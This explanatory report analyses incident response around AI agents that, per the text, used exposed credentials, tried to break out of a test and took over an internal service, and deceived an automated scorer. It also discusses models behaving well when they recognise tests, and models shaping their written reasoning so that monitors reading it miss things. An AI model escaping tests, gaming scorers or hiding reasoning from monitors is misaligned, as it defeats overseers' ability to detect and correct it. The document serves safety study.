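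In early July, the OpenAI leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. That information seems to have stayed with people who had less authority to act on it, whereas at Cruise the people who met regulators already had the missing fact.

The responders treated the July problem as a security flaw and fixed it. An alignment researcher might have asked why the agents were trying to get out, and expected them to look for another way out. A lawyer might have asked about May, when agents had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between that activity and the July attack, but anyone who had traced the May activity at the time would have had a reason to contact Hugging Face six weeks earlier.

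OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test. These plans match the failures in the table. The company also says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but this claim is less convincing because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what to look for.

Outside lawyers, assisted by the security company CrowdStrike, helped run OpenAI's response. In the data-breach studies, this arrangement often kept findings from the people who needed them. But OpenAI published a 37-page report, so lawyers' involvement doesn't have to prevent publication.

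The main errors in the two episodes can be sorted as follows.

| Error | Who had the missing information | Kind of failure | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4o user trial favoured flattery | Nobody had measured it | Measurement | A sycophancy test designed with the researchers on emotional reliance |
| The testers' unease didn't delay GPT-4o | The testers | Teamwork | A written answer to each objection before launch |
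| The sighting in May didn't stop the agents | An internal team | Teamwork | One person whom any team can alert and who can halt a test |
| Agents spent days on impossible tasks | The test's creators, who estimate that 30–40% are impossible | Both | A check for unsolvable tasks before a long run |
| The system card didn't cover the internal model | The researchers who used it | Teamwork, in choosing what to assess | An assessment before any long run inside the company |

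### When a model recognises a test

Better teamwork can't fix an error that all the tests share. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the engineer, the policy lead and the lawyer will all see the same misleadingly good results. Suppose a model would break its rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a violation rate of 0.5% on average. In 60 attempts, they would have a 74% chance of seeing no violations, compared with 5% if the model never recognised a test. Running more attempts would bring the measured rate closer to 0.5% rather than the true 5%.

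OpenAI uses a second model to check Sol's written reasoning for references to how it will be graded or monitored. These were more common than in its predecessor's reasoning, particularly in impossible coding tasks. In Apollo Research's own tests, Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of the earlier model. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower figure could mean either that Sol detects tests less often or that it writes down less of what it detects.

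All these figures depend on visible reasoning. The British institute estimated that Sol, without writing out its reasoning, could solve maths problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for its predecessor. OpenAI found that Sol could follow an instruction about how to write its reasoning in 1.3% of long stretches, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor. The institute also saw some of this ability, but no evidence that it yet defeats monitors that read the reasoning. Monitors given only Sol's actions were much less reliable.

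The Hugging Face agents were not an example of this problem. They knew they were in a test and tried to deceive an automated scorer rather than people. They also wrote out their plans openly, so staff could have read the evidence in time. If they had written down less, even a perfectly organised team might have had nothing to read. This is why METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed fewer visible problems.

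As a partial remedy, OpenAI tests a new model by having it write the next reply in real conversations that people had with an older model. OpenAI found almost no sign that Sol recognised these as tests. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, its estimates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to detect a large change. But replaying ordinary conversations wouldn't reveal what hundreds of agents do together when their tasks are impossible.

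### Hindsight and the missing scorecard

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war and told some of them an outcome. Those readers rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

Responders to the alert of 27 June saw agents in a hacking test probing a network, which could easily have looked like agents doing their assigned task, although the alert looks damning now. Even one of the investigators, who follows these risks professionally, titled a post in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but noted that it was judging in hindsight. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is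 easier to criticise, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against this bias. METR's June post is valuable for that reason, even though its reassurance turned out to be only partly justified. The choice of cases also creates a bias. The GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack are well known because something went wrong, so readers can't use them to estimate how often assessments fail. An estimate should also include cases like OpenAI's cautious warning about Astra, which further tests supported.

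Nobody seems to keep a public count of how often assessments and later events disagreed. A useful record would list each claim with its date, the probability the company gave it, the event that would prove it wrong, and what happened. Readers could then calculate the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a company gives ten kinds of incident a 2% chance each and one of them occurs, its score is 0.096, slightly worse than the 0.090 it would have received by saying 10% each time. Ten claims are too few to judge a company by, and catastrophes are too rare to score at all, so the record would need to include smaller events, such as a test run that staff had to stop. It would also need to give probabilities as numbers, because a Brier score can't be calculated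 from a phrase like "very low".

OpenAI also published forecasts of common kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.5. By the time it wrote the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. Running the old method alongside the new one for one release would have been enough to score the earlier forecasts.
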